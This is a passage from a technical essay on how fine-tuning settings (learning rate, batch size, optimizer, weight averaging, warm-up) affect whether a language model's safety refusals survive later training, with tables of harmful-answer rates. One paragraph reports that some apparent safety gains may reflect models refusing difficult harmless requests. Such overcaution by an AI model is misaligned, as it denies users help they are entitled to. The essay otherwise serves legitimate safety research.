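|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 3.02 | 0.33 | 9.2 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 9.1 | 0.33 | under 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 2.87 | 0.35 | 8.4 | 0.37 | 0.8 |
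| 0.25 | 2.34 | 0.43 | 5.7 | 0.79 | 21.8 |

All four runs fit the later-run data perfectly. The run with the highest learning rate reaches the flattest fit and harms the behaviour by far the most, because a must change to reach a flatter fit. The jump between 0.2 and 0.25 is too large to be explained by the penalty, and comes from the stability limit derived in the next subsection.

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every minimum of the original loss is still a minimum, and Barrett and Dherin note that the penalty can't help training escape from one. It only changes the path training takes, which matters when training could reach many different minima.

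Minibatches add a second term to the penalty. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the analysis to SGD over one pass through the data, where the penalty applies to the gradient of each batch. The squared norm of a batch's gradient averages ‖∇L‖² plus S/B, where S is the total variance of the gradients from single examples. The second term is therefore (η/4) × S/B, or a quarter of the noise scale times S. It can remain at a minimum of the average loss if single examples still have different gradients there. In the installing stage, this should favour weights at which no single refusal example has a steep loss.

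Adam can reverse the effect. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) finds that, without minibatch noise, Adam typically favours steep places, measured by the sum of the absolute slopes. In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) trace this to Adam's memory of earlier gradients and show that it depends on batch size. With large batches, raising β₂ strengthens the pull towards sharp places, so they recommend keeping β₁ and β₂ close together. With small batches, raising β₂ can counteract the pull. The change happens near the batch size at which gradient noise and signal are comparable. Their experiments with small language models and a larger single-pass pretraining run support these predictions.

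For SGD, then, a high learning rate and small batches in the installing stage should leave a flatter behaviour loss. For Adam, the learning rate alone does not determine whether that loss becomes flatter or sharper.

### The edge of stability

At high learning rates, curvature puts a hard limit on where training can settle. Take a loss ½hx² with a single weight x and curvature h. Its slope is hx, so each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηh. The weight stays bounded only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

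h ≤ 2/η.

At a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature limit is 20. With a curvature of 15, each step flips the weight's sign and halves its size. With a curvature of 21, each step multiplies the weight by −1.1, so after 50 steps it is 117 times as large as at the start. In the table above, a learning rate of 0.25 has a limit of 8. The nearest minimum has a sharpness of 9.2, so the run can't settle there and ends at a flatter one.

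In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness tends to rise during full-batch training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. A learning rate that starts comfortably below the limit therefore tends to end up close to it. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods.

The oscillation lowers the curvature, which keeps training from diverging. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this mechanism, called self-stabilization. The loss ½(h + y)x² − gy reproduces it. Here x is the position along the sharpest direction, y is a weight that raises the curvature, and the term −gy represents everything in the data that pushes y up. With learning rate η, each step changes y by η(g − ½x²). While the curvature h + y is below 2/η, x shrinks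 and y rises. Once the curvature passes 2/η, x starts to grow, and when x² exceeds 2g, y falls again. The curvature therefore keeps returning to about 2/η, and on average the oscillation cancels the part of the descent that would raise it further.

Minibatches lower the limit, because the curvature also varies from batch to batch. If it has mean h and variance v, the squared size of x stays bounded only if (1 − ηh)² + η²v is at most 1, which means

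h + v/h ≤ 2/η.

Variation in curvature between batches lowers the average curvature that training can tolerate. At a learning rate η of 0.1, a standard deviation of 8 across batches lowers the limit from 20 to 16. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that Andreyev and Beneventano found SGD hovers near a limit on batch sharpness, which is the curvature along the gradients of individual batches. The sharpness of the full loss can then be well below 2/η.

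Adam's limit is higher because the oscillating gradients alternate in sign and largely cancel in the running average. With β₁ = 0.9, the average shrinks them nineteenfold, which raises the limit from 2/η to 38/η. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the general limit as (2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁). AdamW's weight decay lowers it slightly.

The limit also applies to preconditioned sharpness, the sharpness after rescaling each weight as Adam does. For a single weight, this is the curvature divided by the typical size of the slope. At a learning rate of 0.00002, the limit is 1.9 million. A weight with a curvature of 1,000 and a typical slope of 0.001 has a preconditioned curvature of one million and is stable. If its typical slope fell to 0.0004, it would exceed the limit even if its curvature stayed the same. Ordinary sharpness can keep rising while preconditioned sharpness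 stays at the limit, if the typical slopes rise too.

In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) derive such limits for any optimizer that carries information from one step to the next, and test them on a small image classifier with full-batch training. The measured edge ranged from 0.79 to 21 times the theoretical limit. AdaGrad, an older adaptive optimizer, showed the largest departures. Adam and AdamW stayed within 4% of the theoretical limit at the median. For plain gradient descent, the measured edge rose to 1.6 times the limit as the learning rate increased. Lee and Lee attribute the differences to optimizers not always moving along the sharpest direction, and get more consistent results when they measure curvature along the steps actually taken.

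According to the edge-of-stability account, a higher learning rate in the stage that installs a behaviour should force training into regions where that stage's loss is flatter. If that loss is the behaviour loss, moderate weight changes during later training should raise it less, making the behaviour more likely to survive.

### Whether language models train at the edge

Most of these results come from small image classifiers. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pretraining runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training at various learning rates. If the simulation stays bounded at the actual learning rate but diverges at a slightly higher one, the model is at the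 edge of stability. In one run, the simulation stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

The loss also always curved slightly downwards in some directions, usually by less than a tenth of its largest upward curvature. This makes a quadratic approximation diverge at any learning rate, even though the real training is stable. The researchers therefore added enough upward curvature to cancel the downward curvature before testing for the edge of stability.

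Pretraining was often, but not always, at the edge of stability. It left the edge after a large enough cut in the learning rate, and runs below a certain batch size were not at the edge after the early phase of training. The runs with smaller batches also used different learning rates, so the batch size result does not isolate the effect of gradient noise. When the learning rate was too high, training went far beyond the edge and ended with a higher loss.

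Kalra and colleagues earlier found similar behaviour in small GPT-style models trained with AdamW. Preconditioned sharpness fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed near the stability limit while the rate was constant, and rose as it decayed. They also found the gradual rise in sharpness that precedes the edge of stability in the released checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a modified form of the edge for Muon, a newer optimizer.

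These measurements concern pretraining and the stage just after it. Fine-tuning usually uses lower learning rates and smaller batches, the conditions under which Cai and colleagues saw the edge disappear, so many later runs may never reach it. A later run can also start beyond the edge if its learning rate is much higher than the very low rate at which the previous training ended. The first steps would then overshoot in the sharpest directions and move the weights towards a flatter region, as in the two-weight example at a rate of 0.25, so much of the damage would happen early in the run.

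### Lazy and rich training

Training is lazy when the weights move so little that the model's outputs change almost linearly with them. The model then fits new data by recombining features it already has. In rich training, the features themselves change, and a higher learning rate makes training richer. Behaviours that depend on the old features should therefore survive lazy training better than rich training.

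Rofin and colleagues measured this through feature drift, the average angle between the main directions of a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. At equal training loss, higher learning rates rotated these directions more. The differences between learning rates appeared in the earliest steps and then grew more slowly.

Their explanation is that a step rotates the features by an angle roughly proportional to its size, while each further increase in step size lowers the loss by less. Suppose a step of size z lowers the loss by z − z²/2 and rotates the features by z. A step of 0.2 then lowers the loss by 0.18, or 0.9 per unit of rotation, while a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5 per unit of rotation. At these rates, the run with large steps must rotate the features 1.8 times as far to reach the same loss.

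Their toy model shows the same effect with SGD. It has 100 features, each with a strength equal to the product of two weights, like a and b above. The model starts with the features of an old task and trains on a new task that needs only some of them. Small and large learning rates both fit the new data almost perfectly, but the large one erases much more of the features that only the old task needed. Rofin and colleagues relate this to earlier theory in which SGD near the stability limit behaves as if it had started from smaller weights, so the starting point has less influence on the final weights.

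The toy model also connects feature drift to sharpness. At the same learning rate, a sharper starting point put training closer to the stability limit, and the model forgot more. A model that is sharper after pretraining may therefore forget more in a later run with the same settings.

### Opposite predictions for the two stages

For SGD, all of these effects push training toward flatter regions of the loss being trained. That loss includes the behaviour while it is being installed, but not during later training. A high learning rate should therefore make the behaviour more robust when used during installation, and damage it more when used afterwards.

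A simple bound shows how unequal the two effects can be. Suppose the installing stage minimizes only the behaviour loss by gradient descent with learning rate η₁, and ends at the edge. The largest curvature is then 2/η₁, so under the quadratic approximation a later move of length r raises the behaviour loss by at most

½r² × 2/η₁ = r²/η₁.

If the later run takes a fixed number of steps with learning rate η₂ and the gradient hardly changes, r is proportional to η₂. Doubling the first learning rate then halves the bound, and doubling η₂ quadruples it. If the later run instead stops at a chosen loss, r grows more slowly with η₂, or not at all.

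Kalra and colleagues provide some evidence about how the learning rate in the second stage affects a model's general abilities. They worked out the learning rate above which a fine-tuning step would raise the pretraining loss. Rates below it gave better results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while rates above it gave better results on school maths problems. A high rate in the later run can thus improve performance on the new task but weaken older abilities.

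The prediction for the installing stage is less certain. The edge of stability limits the sharpness of the whole training loss, and refusals may contribute only a small part of that loss. If refusals make up 2% of the examples, the curvature of the behaviour loss in some direction could be up to 50 times the limit, provided the loss on the other examples does not curve downwards in that direction. The learning rate also usually decays towards the end of a stage, which lets the sharpness rise again. With Adam, the limit depends on the size of the gradients in the installing stage, and a later run on other data will have different gradients.

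Training at the edge of stability also helps some examples more than others. Kwag and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and, when it reached the edge, split the run into two copies. They halved the learning rate in one, which took it away from the edge, and left the other unchanged. The copy that stayed at the edge learned atypical and mislabelled images faster, and typical and borderline ones more slowly. A group of examples benefited only if its gradients pointed along the sharpest direction and did not fade during training.

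The second condition matters for refusals. Language models train with the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient almost vanishes once the model is confident of the right answer. When Kwag and colleagues used this loss, only the mislabelled images still benefited from time at the edge. If stock refusals behave like other quickly learned examples, they would benefit little. In a later run, time at the edge might speed up learning from the few examples that fit the model's existing behaviour worst. This is speculative, since the effect weakened as the number of classes grew, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

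The stage that installs a behaviour is also further training on top of everything the model learned earlier. Raising the learning rate in that stage to protect refusals may therefore make the model lose some abilities from pretraining.

### Whether noise matters when each example is seen once

The main objection to the noise part of this theory is that the evidence for it comes from training that repeats the same data many times. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Implicit Bias* that when a model sees each example only once, gradient noise slows training but does not lead the model to a different solution.

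Researchers trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and two image classifiers at various batch sizes, and compared the runs after equal numbers of steps. When the data repeated, the runs with small batches eventually reached a lower test loss. When the data did not repeat, larger batches were always better.

A further experiment tested whether noisy runs follow a different path from less noisy ones. Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with a batch size of 64 and raised it to 512 after 60% of the run. The loss dropped quickly and then followed the same curve as that of a model trained with large batches from the start, but with a delay. The two models' predictions also came to match about as closely as those of two large-batch models with different random starting weights. The researchers call this shared route the golden path. For quadratic losses with constant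 noise, they prove that the noisy run's average position follows the noiseless path exactly.

This conflicts with the analysis behind the minibatch penalty, which applies to a single pass over the data. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but report no such effect on the model's predictions. If they are right, the batch size of a later single-pass run should have little effect on which behaviours survive for the same number of steps.

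The objection is weaker when data repeats, and Cattaneo and Shigida point out that parts of post-training make several passes over the data and are prone to overfitting. Noise has a clear effect in that setting. Smith, Elsen and De (2020) found in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that small and moderate batches could beat very large ones on test data after the same number of steps, even when the large batches had reached a lower training loss.

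Similar predictions also do not guarantee similar curvature. Vyas and colleagues compared losses and predictions on data like the training data, and they say the golden path does not hold in any simple form for the weights themselves. Two models could agree on ordinary web text and still respond differently to later fine-tuning. Cattaneo and Shigida cite evidence that sharpness after single-pass pretraining is related to later forgetting. A direct test would be to train two models with different batch sizes, equalize the noise at the end, and then train both further in the same way.

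The objection does not apply to the learning rate, because the penalty on steep places and the edge of stability both arise in full-batch training, which has no gradient noise. Even if batch size turns out not to matter in one-pass runs, the predictions for a high learning rate would still be opposite in the two stages.

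## Setting the learning rate, batch size and length of the later run

An experiment that varies both the learning rate and the batch size should show whether the learning rate matters more in a single pass over the data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca at each combination of two learning rates and four batch sizes. The table lists the eight runs in order of noise scale, the learning rate η divided by the batch size B. Both ratios are given as multiples of their values in the last row, the run with Meta's recommended settings.

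| Learning rate η | Batch size B | η/B | η/√B | Fully harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 16 | 20 | 7.1 | 46.4% |
| 0.00005 | 32 | 10 | 5.0 | 37.9% |
| 0.00002 | 16 | 8 | 2.8 | 23.6% |
| 0.00005 | 64 | 5 | 3.5 | 31.5% |
| 0.00002 | 32 | 4 | 2.0 | 20.6% |
| 0.00005 | 128 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 34.2% |
| 0.00002 | 64 | 2 | 1.4 | 15.8% |
| 0.00002 | 128 | 1 | 1.0 | 16.1% |

Harmful answers do not become rarer down the table as η/B falls, as would be expected under plain SGD, where the steady movement of the weights and their random displacement in a single pass are both proportional to η/B. The run with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 128 gave harmful answers 34.2% of the time, against 23.6% for the run at 0.00002 with a batch size of 16, even though its η/B was less than a third as large.

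Qi and colleagues used AdamW, so the square-root rule is a fairer test. When gradient noise dominates, both kinds of movement depend on η/√B rather than η/B. This ratio orders the runs better, but it still puts the same two runs in the wrong order. When the gradients are steady, Adam moves a weight by about η per step, so the total over one pass is proportional to η/B, which failed to order the runs correctly.

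The learning rate alone predicts harm better than either ratio. Every run at 0.00005 produced more harmful answers than every run at 0.00002. Multiplying the rate by 2.5 roughly doubled the harmful answers at each batch size, while cutting the batch size eightfold raised them by less than half. The size of the individual steps therefore seems to matter, as well as the total distance they add up to.

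The evidence is thin because there is only one figure for each setting. The gap between 23.6% and 34.2% is 35 of the 330 test requests, which is too large to be explained by the choice of requests, but nobody knows how much the figures would change if the same runs were repeated. The small reversals between batch sizes of 64 and 128 could easily be chance. A bigger problem is that the runs were not compared at equal loss on Alpaca. With about 50,000 examples, a batch size of 16 gives about 3,100 steps and a batch size of 128 only 390, so the runs probably learned different amounts.

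### Comparing runs that learn about as much

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, provide better evidence. They trained two Llama chat models for two passes over each of two tasks: MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer. For each, they compared a high learning rate and large batch with a lower rate and smaller batch, using three random seeds. The last column gives the average change on five other tests, two of which concern harmful requests.

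| Model and new task | Learning rate | Batch size | Gain on new task (points) | Change on other tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 0.00005 | 128 | 9.3 | −33.0 |
| | 0.00001 | 16 | 12.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 0.00005 | 128 | 22.6 | −25.9 |
| | 0.000005 | 32 | 18.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 0.0001 | 128 | 4.3 | −24.0 |
| | 0.00002 | 16 | 6.2 | −2.7 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 0.0001 | 128 | 26.3 | −20.8 |
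| | 0.00002 | 16 | 24.6 | −3.9 |

In three of the four pairs, the damaging run had the lower ratio of learning rate to batch size, the same reversal as in the experiment on refusals. The square-root ratio was higher in the damaging run in all four pairs, as expected. On MMLU, the damaging runs also learned less, so learning more can't explain the damage.

The trade is less favourable for some tasks. Joshi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on three new tasks, using 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size. For science questions and tool use, some settings gave large gains while the average over nine earlier abilities fell by less than three points. For questions from the US bar exam, the best compromise gained 23 points but lowered that average by 10. Limiting the loss to two points reduced the gain to 7. The score on a test of refusing harmful prompts fell from 77.2 to 65.2 at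 the best compromise for the bar exam, but only to 75.1 for science and 73.8 for tool use.

These results also bear on a dispute over whether supervised fine-tuning itself causes forgetting. Some researchers think it does, because it trains a model on text that the model did not write. In self-distillation, the model instead writes its own answers, and a copy of it that has seen a correct answer guides the training. Joshi and colleagues found that self-distillation tolerated a wider range of learning rates and did better on the bar exam, but well-tuned supervised fine-tuning roughly matched it on the other two tasks. Studies that compare methods at only one learning rate can therefore mistake an effect of the learning rate for an effect of the method.

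Rofin and colleagues compared runs at the same training loss. They trained four models, OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3, on the preferred responses in Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations rated by people. They held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up and trained until the model overfitted or reached 30,000 steps. Because the learning rate did not decay as it usually does, they could compare runs at any loss that all of them reached without decay confounding the results. They measured the larger drop in general ability at higher learning rates, described earlier, on six multiple-choice tests.

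Equal training loss does not guarantee equal performance on new examples, so Rofin and colleagues decline to say how to balance forgetting against success on the new task. Their tests may also understate the loss of behaviours such as refusal. Joshi and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable and that most of the damage appeared when the model had to write its own answer.

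Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, using two practical tasks, medical calculations from patient notes and matching shopping searches to products. A learning rate of 0.000001 usually preserved more general ability than higher rates and did about as well on the new task. In some cases, though, the low rate still caused noticeable forgetting, and in others the model learned the task less well. They count 0.000005 as fairly high, whereas most of the gentle runs by Joshi and colleagues used 0.00001 or more, so no single learning rate is safe across models and tasks.

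A lower rate can even do more damage than a higher one if the run ends too soon. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports short fine-tuning runs on reasoning with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without post-training. Its IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% after one pass at 0.00005, but to 40.5% after one pass at 0.00001. The model also learned less at the lower rate, scoring 28.7% on a mathematics competition against 44.3% at the higher rate. A second pass at the lower rate raised the mathematics score to 39.0% but left IFEval at 41.6%. The lower rate may have done more damage because a model partway through learning a new style of answer does badly at both the old style and the new one. The rule to prefer a low learning rate applies only to runs long enough to learn the task.

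### Why larger steps cost more

Rofin and colleagues based their explanation of the extra damage on the first 100 steps of training. For each step, they computed the loss and the feature drift at points along the line between the old and new weights. The last part of a large step rotated the features without reducing the loss much.

The simple model used earlier, in which a step of size z lowers the loss by z − z²/2 and rotates the features by z, shows how much a smaller step can save. The rotation per unit of loss is

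z/(z − z²/2) = 1/(1 − z/2).

Halving the step from 1 to 0.5 lowers this value from 2 to 1.33, and two more halvings lower it to 1.14 and then 1.07. It never falls below 1, because learning the task requires some rotation at any step size. Reducing the learning rate should therefore help a lot when it is high but very little when it is already low.

This could also explain the order of the refusal results. If two runs lower the loss by about the same amount, the model predicts that their drift depends on the size of each step, not the number of steps. Batch size would then matter less than the learning rate, as it did in the refusal runs.

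Lin and colleagues derive a bound with the same shape by a different route. They treat the model as a way of compressing text, and measure forgetting by how much longer its encoding of the old data becomes. If fine-tuning shortens the encoding of the new data by Δ, the old data's encoding lengthens by at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where λ is the size of each change to the model's output probabilities, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term and leave the first untouched. Since this is only an upper limit, it can't prove that a particular run with larger steps will forget more.

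Their analysis also explains why some datasets need lower learning rates. The largest safe step is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens per example that the model finds very improbable, so examples with four times as many such tokens would need steps half as large. In the shopping task, training on full written reasoning required the lowest learning rate, but with bare labels, which contain fewer improbable tokens, a rate five times as high worked about as well. This is one of the few predictions a developer can make before training starts, by counting these tokens.

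The toy model of Rofin and colleagues shows a related effect over a whole run. Each feature's strength is a product of two weights, a and b. If the loss has slope G with respect to that product, one step of gradient descent changes a by −ηGb and b by −ηGa. Multiplying out gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²G²) × old (a² − b²).

In this kind of model, a large difference between a² and b² makes training lazy. The difference would never change with infinitely small steps, but finite steps shrink it. If G stays at 1, a thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.01 preserve 90% of the difference, while a hundred steps at 0.1 preserve only 37%, even though the learning rate times the number of steps is 10 in both cases. The run with larger steps ends up less tied to its starting weights, so it loses more of the features that only the old task needed.

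### Distance, curvature and uneven losses

The idea that training settings control forgetting predates chat models. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh et al., 2020) applied the quadratic estimate to networks that learn one task after another. Under that estimate, forgetting is at most half the sharpness after the first task times the square of the distance the weights move during the second.

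In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) first trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on one of three safety tasks: recognizing toxic statements, answering questions without social bias, or responding well to criticism of an unsafe remark. They then trained it for 100 steps on ordinary question answering. Higher learning rates in this second stage caused more forgetting of the safety tasks. Even at a learning rate of 0.00001, training on school science questions cut accuracy on the bias questions from about 98% to 55%. The toxicity task lost only 7 points, and the task on responding to criticism lost 3.

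Sharpness after the first stage accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting, but this result covers only six tasks and estimates sharpness from only 50 training examples per task.

Average accuracy can hide larger losses for particular groups of people. When a model trained on a toxicity task was then trained on yes-or-no general knowledge questions, its accuracy on toxicity fell by 38 points overall, and by 10 points more for statements about Muslims. Ung and colleagues call this extra loss biased forgetting. The groups ranked similarly by loss after different second tasks, so testing one later run may help predict which groups another run will affect most. Further training on only 5% of the safety data, about 113 examples, nearly restored the original accuracy, so much of the lost ability was probably suppressed rather than erased.

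Although distance appears in the bound, it may be a poor warning sign in practice. Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further from the original tended to answer more harmful requests, but Joshi and colleagues tracked several measures of distance during training and saw no clear difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. The training loss did not distinguish the two groups either. A developer therefore has to test the behaviour itself, or something closely related to it.

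### Tuning for refusals

Kim and colleagues searched for settings that preserve refusals. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of passes and gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several small batches before each step, so it acts like a larger batch. They also trained the gentler runs for longer to make up for slower learning. On Dolly, the improvement described earlier lowered the attack success rate of Llama-2-7b-Chat to 4.62%. On Alpaca, the best settings lowered it from 18.46% to 8.08%.

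It is less clear whether the tuned models were equally useful. Kim and colleagues measured usefulness with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4o grades answers in short conversations. The score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 on Dolly and fell from 4.98 to 4.67 on Alpaca. But the paper also reports 3.88 for what appears to be the same untuned Dolly run, a discrepancy larger than either change. On complicated but harmless prompts, tuning lowered the Dolly model's score from 80.48 to 74.76 and the scores of Qwen and Phi models by 5 to 9 points. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from models becoming less willing to help with difficult requests.

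MT-Bench also measures general conversation rather than how well the model learned Dolly, so this is not a matched-loss comparison. Kim and colleagues don't list the best settings, so the result is hard to reuse. The result does show that default settings can greatly exaggerate how much refusal a model must lose when trained on a dataset. But the data still matter, since training on ORCA left refusals almost intact without such tuning.

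### Averaging the weights

Kim and colleagues got even lower attack success rates, 2.70% on Dolly and 3.08% on Alpaca, from a moving average of the weights. This comparison is closer to a fair one, because the averaged Dolly model scored 80.00 on the harmless prompts, almost the same as the untuned model. After each step, the new average is

0.25 × old average + 0.75 × current weights.

The paper attributes the result to the influence of the original weights, but its formula gives them very little influence. Their share of the average shrinks fourfold at every step and is about one in a million after ten steps. The averaged weights are therefore almost identical to the latest weights. Either the code differs from the formula, or the benefit has another source.

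A much longer average does stay near the original model. Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, show that in short runs it trails well behind the current weights. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and approaches its target of 1 in a direction with curvature h. After training time t, the weight has covered 1 − e^(−ht) of the distance, and its average over the run has covered 1 − (1 − e^(−ht))/(ht). When ht is 0.2, the weight has covered 18% and the average 9%; when ht is 10, the weight has covered nearly 100% and the average 90%. Averaging therefore roughly halves the movement in flat directions, where learning is slow, and has little effect in steep ones.

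In the earlier two-weight example, where the slow weight did nearly all the damage, averaging the weights over the hundred steps lowers the behaviour loss from 20.6 to 7.3 but raises the later-run loss from 0.07 to 0.20. Stopping after 45 steps gives the same later-run loss with a behaviour loss of 7.1, so without noise, averaging does no better here than stopping early. With noisy gradients, averaging can also cancel random movement, which is why people usually use it. Block and Zhang treat the average's lag as a defect and propose a correction. If the lag is what protects refusals, their corrected average should protect them less.

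Experiments differ on whether mixing the original and fine-tuned models reduces performance on the fine-tuned task. On Lin and colleagues' medical task, mixing raised the average general-ability score from 0.69 to 0.73 but cut the task score from 0.53 to 0.20. In *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that a combined model kept general knowledge and also beat the fine-tuned model on its own task. They attribute this to the fine-tuned model having adapted too far. Mixing may therefore help when a run has overfitted, but undo useful learning when it has not.

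### Warm-up and the first steps

Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually from near zero at the start of a run. It should matter with Adam, because at the first step both of Adam's running averages contain only one gradient, so it moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, however small that weight's gradient. In a model with 7 billion weights, a learning rate of 0.00002 gives a first step of length 0.00002 × √7,000,000,000, or about 1.7. Starting at a twentieth of that rate makes the step a twentieth as long and the curvature term in the damage 400 times smaller.

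Chen, Wen and colleagues argue in *A Better Start* that warm-up keeps early training inside a "safety basin", a region around the original weights where the model still behaves well. They illustrate this by plotting the loss of RoBERTa, an older language model, along one direction. Their evidence is about stability and accuracy on new tasks, so it supports the same claim about refusals only by analogy. When training becomes unstable, their method also increases the loss, and hence the intended step, to help the model escape poor solutions near its starting point. That could improve performance on the new task while doing more harm to an old behaviour.

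Warm-up is not enough to make a high learning rate safe. Joshi and colleagues used it for the first tenth of training in all their Qwen runs and still saw catastrophic forgetting at high rates. The forgetting began early, so they doubt that fewer passes would have prevented it. Rofin and colleagues likewise saw rapid forgetting at the start of training on a second dataset, Tülu 3, followed by little further change.

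### A procedure for choosing the settings

These results suggest setting the learning rate first, because it has the largest effect, then the batch size, and finally the stopping point. Before starting, the developer needs a target loss on held-out examples of the new task, a test of the behaviour, and a test of harmless requests. A few tests can be enough. For Qwen2.5-7B, Joshi and colleagues found that three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, led to the same settings as all nine.

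1. Choose the smallest learning rate that reaches the target loss within the available training time. If the rate is too low, the loss is still falling when the run ends, or levels off above the target. The model may then be worse at the new task and at old ones, as Qwen3-14B-Base was. If the rate is too high, the behaviour test deteriorates early in the run while the loss is no better than at a lower rate. Once two neighbouring rates give similar results on the behaviour test, going lower is unlikely to help much.

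2. Start with a small batch, such as 16, and try a larger one at the same learning rate. Below the rate at which severe forgetting began, Joshi and colleagues found that smaller batches learned the task at least as well without extra forgetting, probably because they allowed more steps. If the batch is too small, the loss jumps about and repeated runs give different results. If it is too large, the run has too few steps to reach the target, and it is tempting to raise the learning rate to compensate. When the task really does need a high rate, a larger batch may be the safer choice, since it generally reduced harmful answers in the experiments on Llama 2.

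3. Stop at the first checkpoint that reaches the target on held-out examples. Stopping too early leaves the task unlearned. Stopping too late shows up as a training loss that keeps falling while the held-out loss stays flat or rises. If the behaviour has already collapsed by the first checkpoint, the remedy is a lower learning rate, because an earlier stop would sacrifice the task as well.

Joshi and colleagues tested a version of this search that halves the range of learning rates each time, moving to lower rates if earlier abilities have fallen by more than two points and to higher rates otherwise. It needed four runs per task instead of 21. Its settings for science and tool use were as good as those from the full search, but its settings for the bar exam scored 2.7 points lower on the combined measure of learning and retention.

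A refusal score may improve late in a run because the model is losing general competence. Qi and colleagues found that extra passes over Alpaca did not necessarily produce more harmful answers, and suggested that overfitting had made the model worse at answering harmful requests too. The test of harmless requests helps to detect this, because a less competent model should do worse on both harmless and harmful requests.

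## Choosing the optimizer and the weights to train

Learning rates can't be compared directly across optimizers, because each optimizer measures the size of a step differently. To first order, each update rule gives the step that lowers the loss most among all steps of a given size. For SGD, size means the Euclidean length of the vector of all weight changes. For Adam, it is roughly the largest change in any single weight. For Muon, it is the spectral norm of the change to a weight matrix, which is the largest change this makes to the matrix's output for any input of length 1.

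Any matrix is a sum of separate links from an input direction to an output direction, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon takes the running sum of a weight matrix's gradients and sets its nonzero singular values to about 1, so the update is about as large along weak links as along strong ones. Practitioners usually keep Adam for embeddings and for weights that don't form matrices.

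Suppose a 2 × 2 weight matrix has a gradient with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its singular values are 9, for inputs along (1, 1), and 1, for inputs along (1, −1). The table compares single updates without momentum. It omits the minus sign and treats Adam as using only the sign of each gradient entry. With all three updates scaled to a Euclidean length of 1, the last two columns show how much each update changes the matrix's output for an input of length 1.

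| Optimizer | Rows of the update before scaling | Inputs along (1, 1) | Inputs along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (5, 4), (4, 5) | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Adam | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If the behaviour loss rises with the square of the output change, Muon does 41 times as much damage as SGD when the behaviour's prompts produce inputs along (1, −1), and Adam does none. When the prompts produce inputs along (1, 1), Muon does about half as much damage as the others. Muon should therefore be riskier for behaviours in directions that the new task barely uses, and safer for behaviours that share the new task's main directions. Muon's step also lowers the new task's loss by 7.1 per unit of length, against about 9 for the others, so it would have to move further to reduce that loss as much.

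Adam's update depends on how the gradient lines up with individual weights. A gradient with rows (9, 0) and (0, 1) also has singular values 9 and 1, but Adam and Muon produce the same update for it.

### Using Muon on a model pretrained with Adam

Most open models were pretrained with Adam, although some recent large ones, such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, used Muon. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) tested the effect of changing optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained two 561-million-parameter models, one with Adam and one with Muon, and fine-tuned each with both optimizers on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Each model did best with the optimizer it was pretrained with. The Adam-pretrained model's perplexity fell to 71.0% of its starting value with Adam and 71.9% with Muon. The Muon-pretrained model's perplexity fell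 to 71.6% with Muon and 73.9% with Adam.

They then trained Llama 2 7B, which Meta had pretrained with Adam, on mathematics problems. They chose the best learning rate for each method and measured how much commonsense reasoning the model lost.

| Method | School maths score | Commonsense score (63.5 before training) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, all weights | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| Muon, all weights | 57.4 | 55.4 |
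| Adam, LoRA | 59.6 | 57.7 |
| Muon, LoRA | 59.6 | 56.9 |

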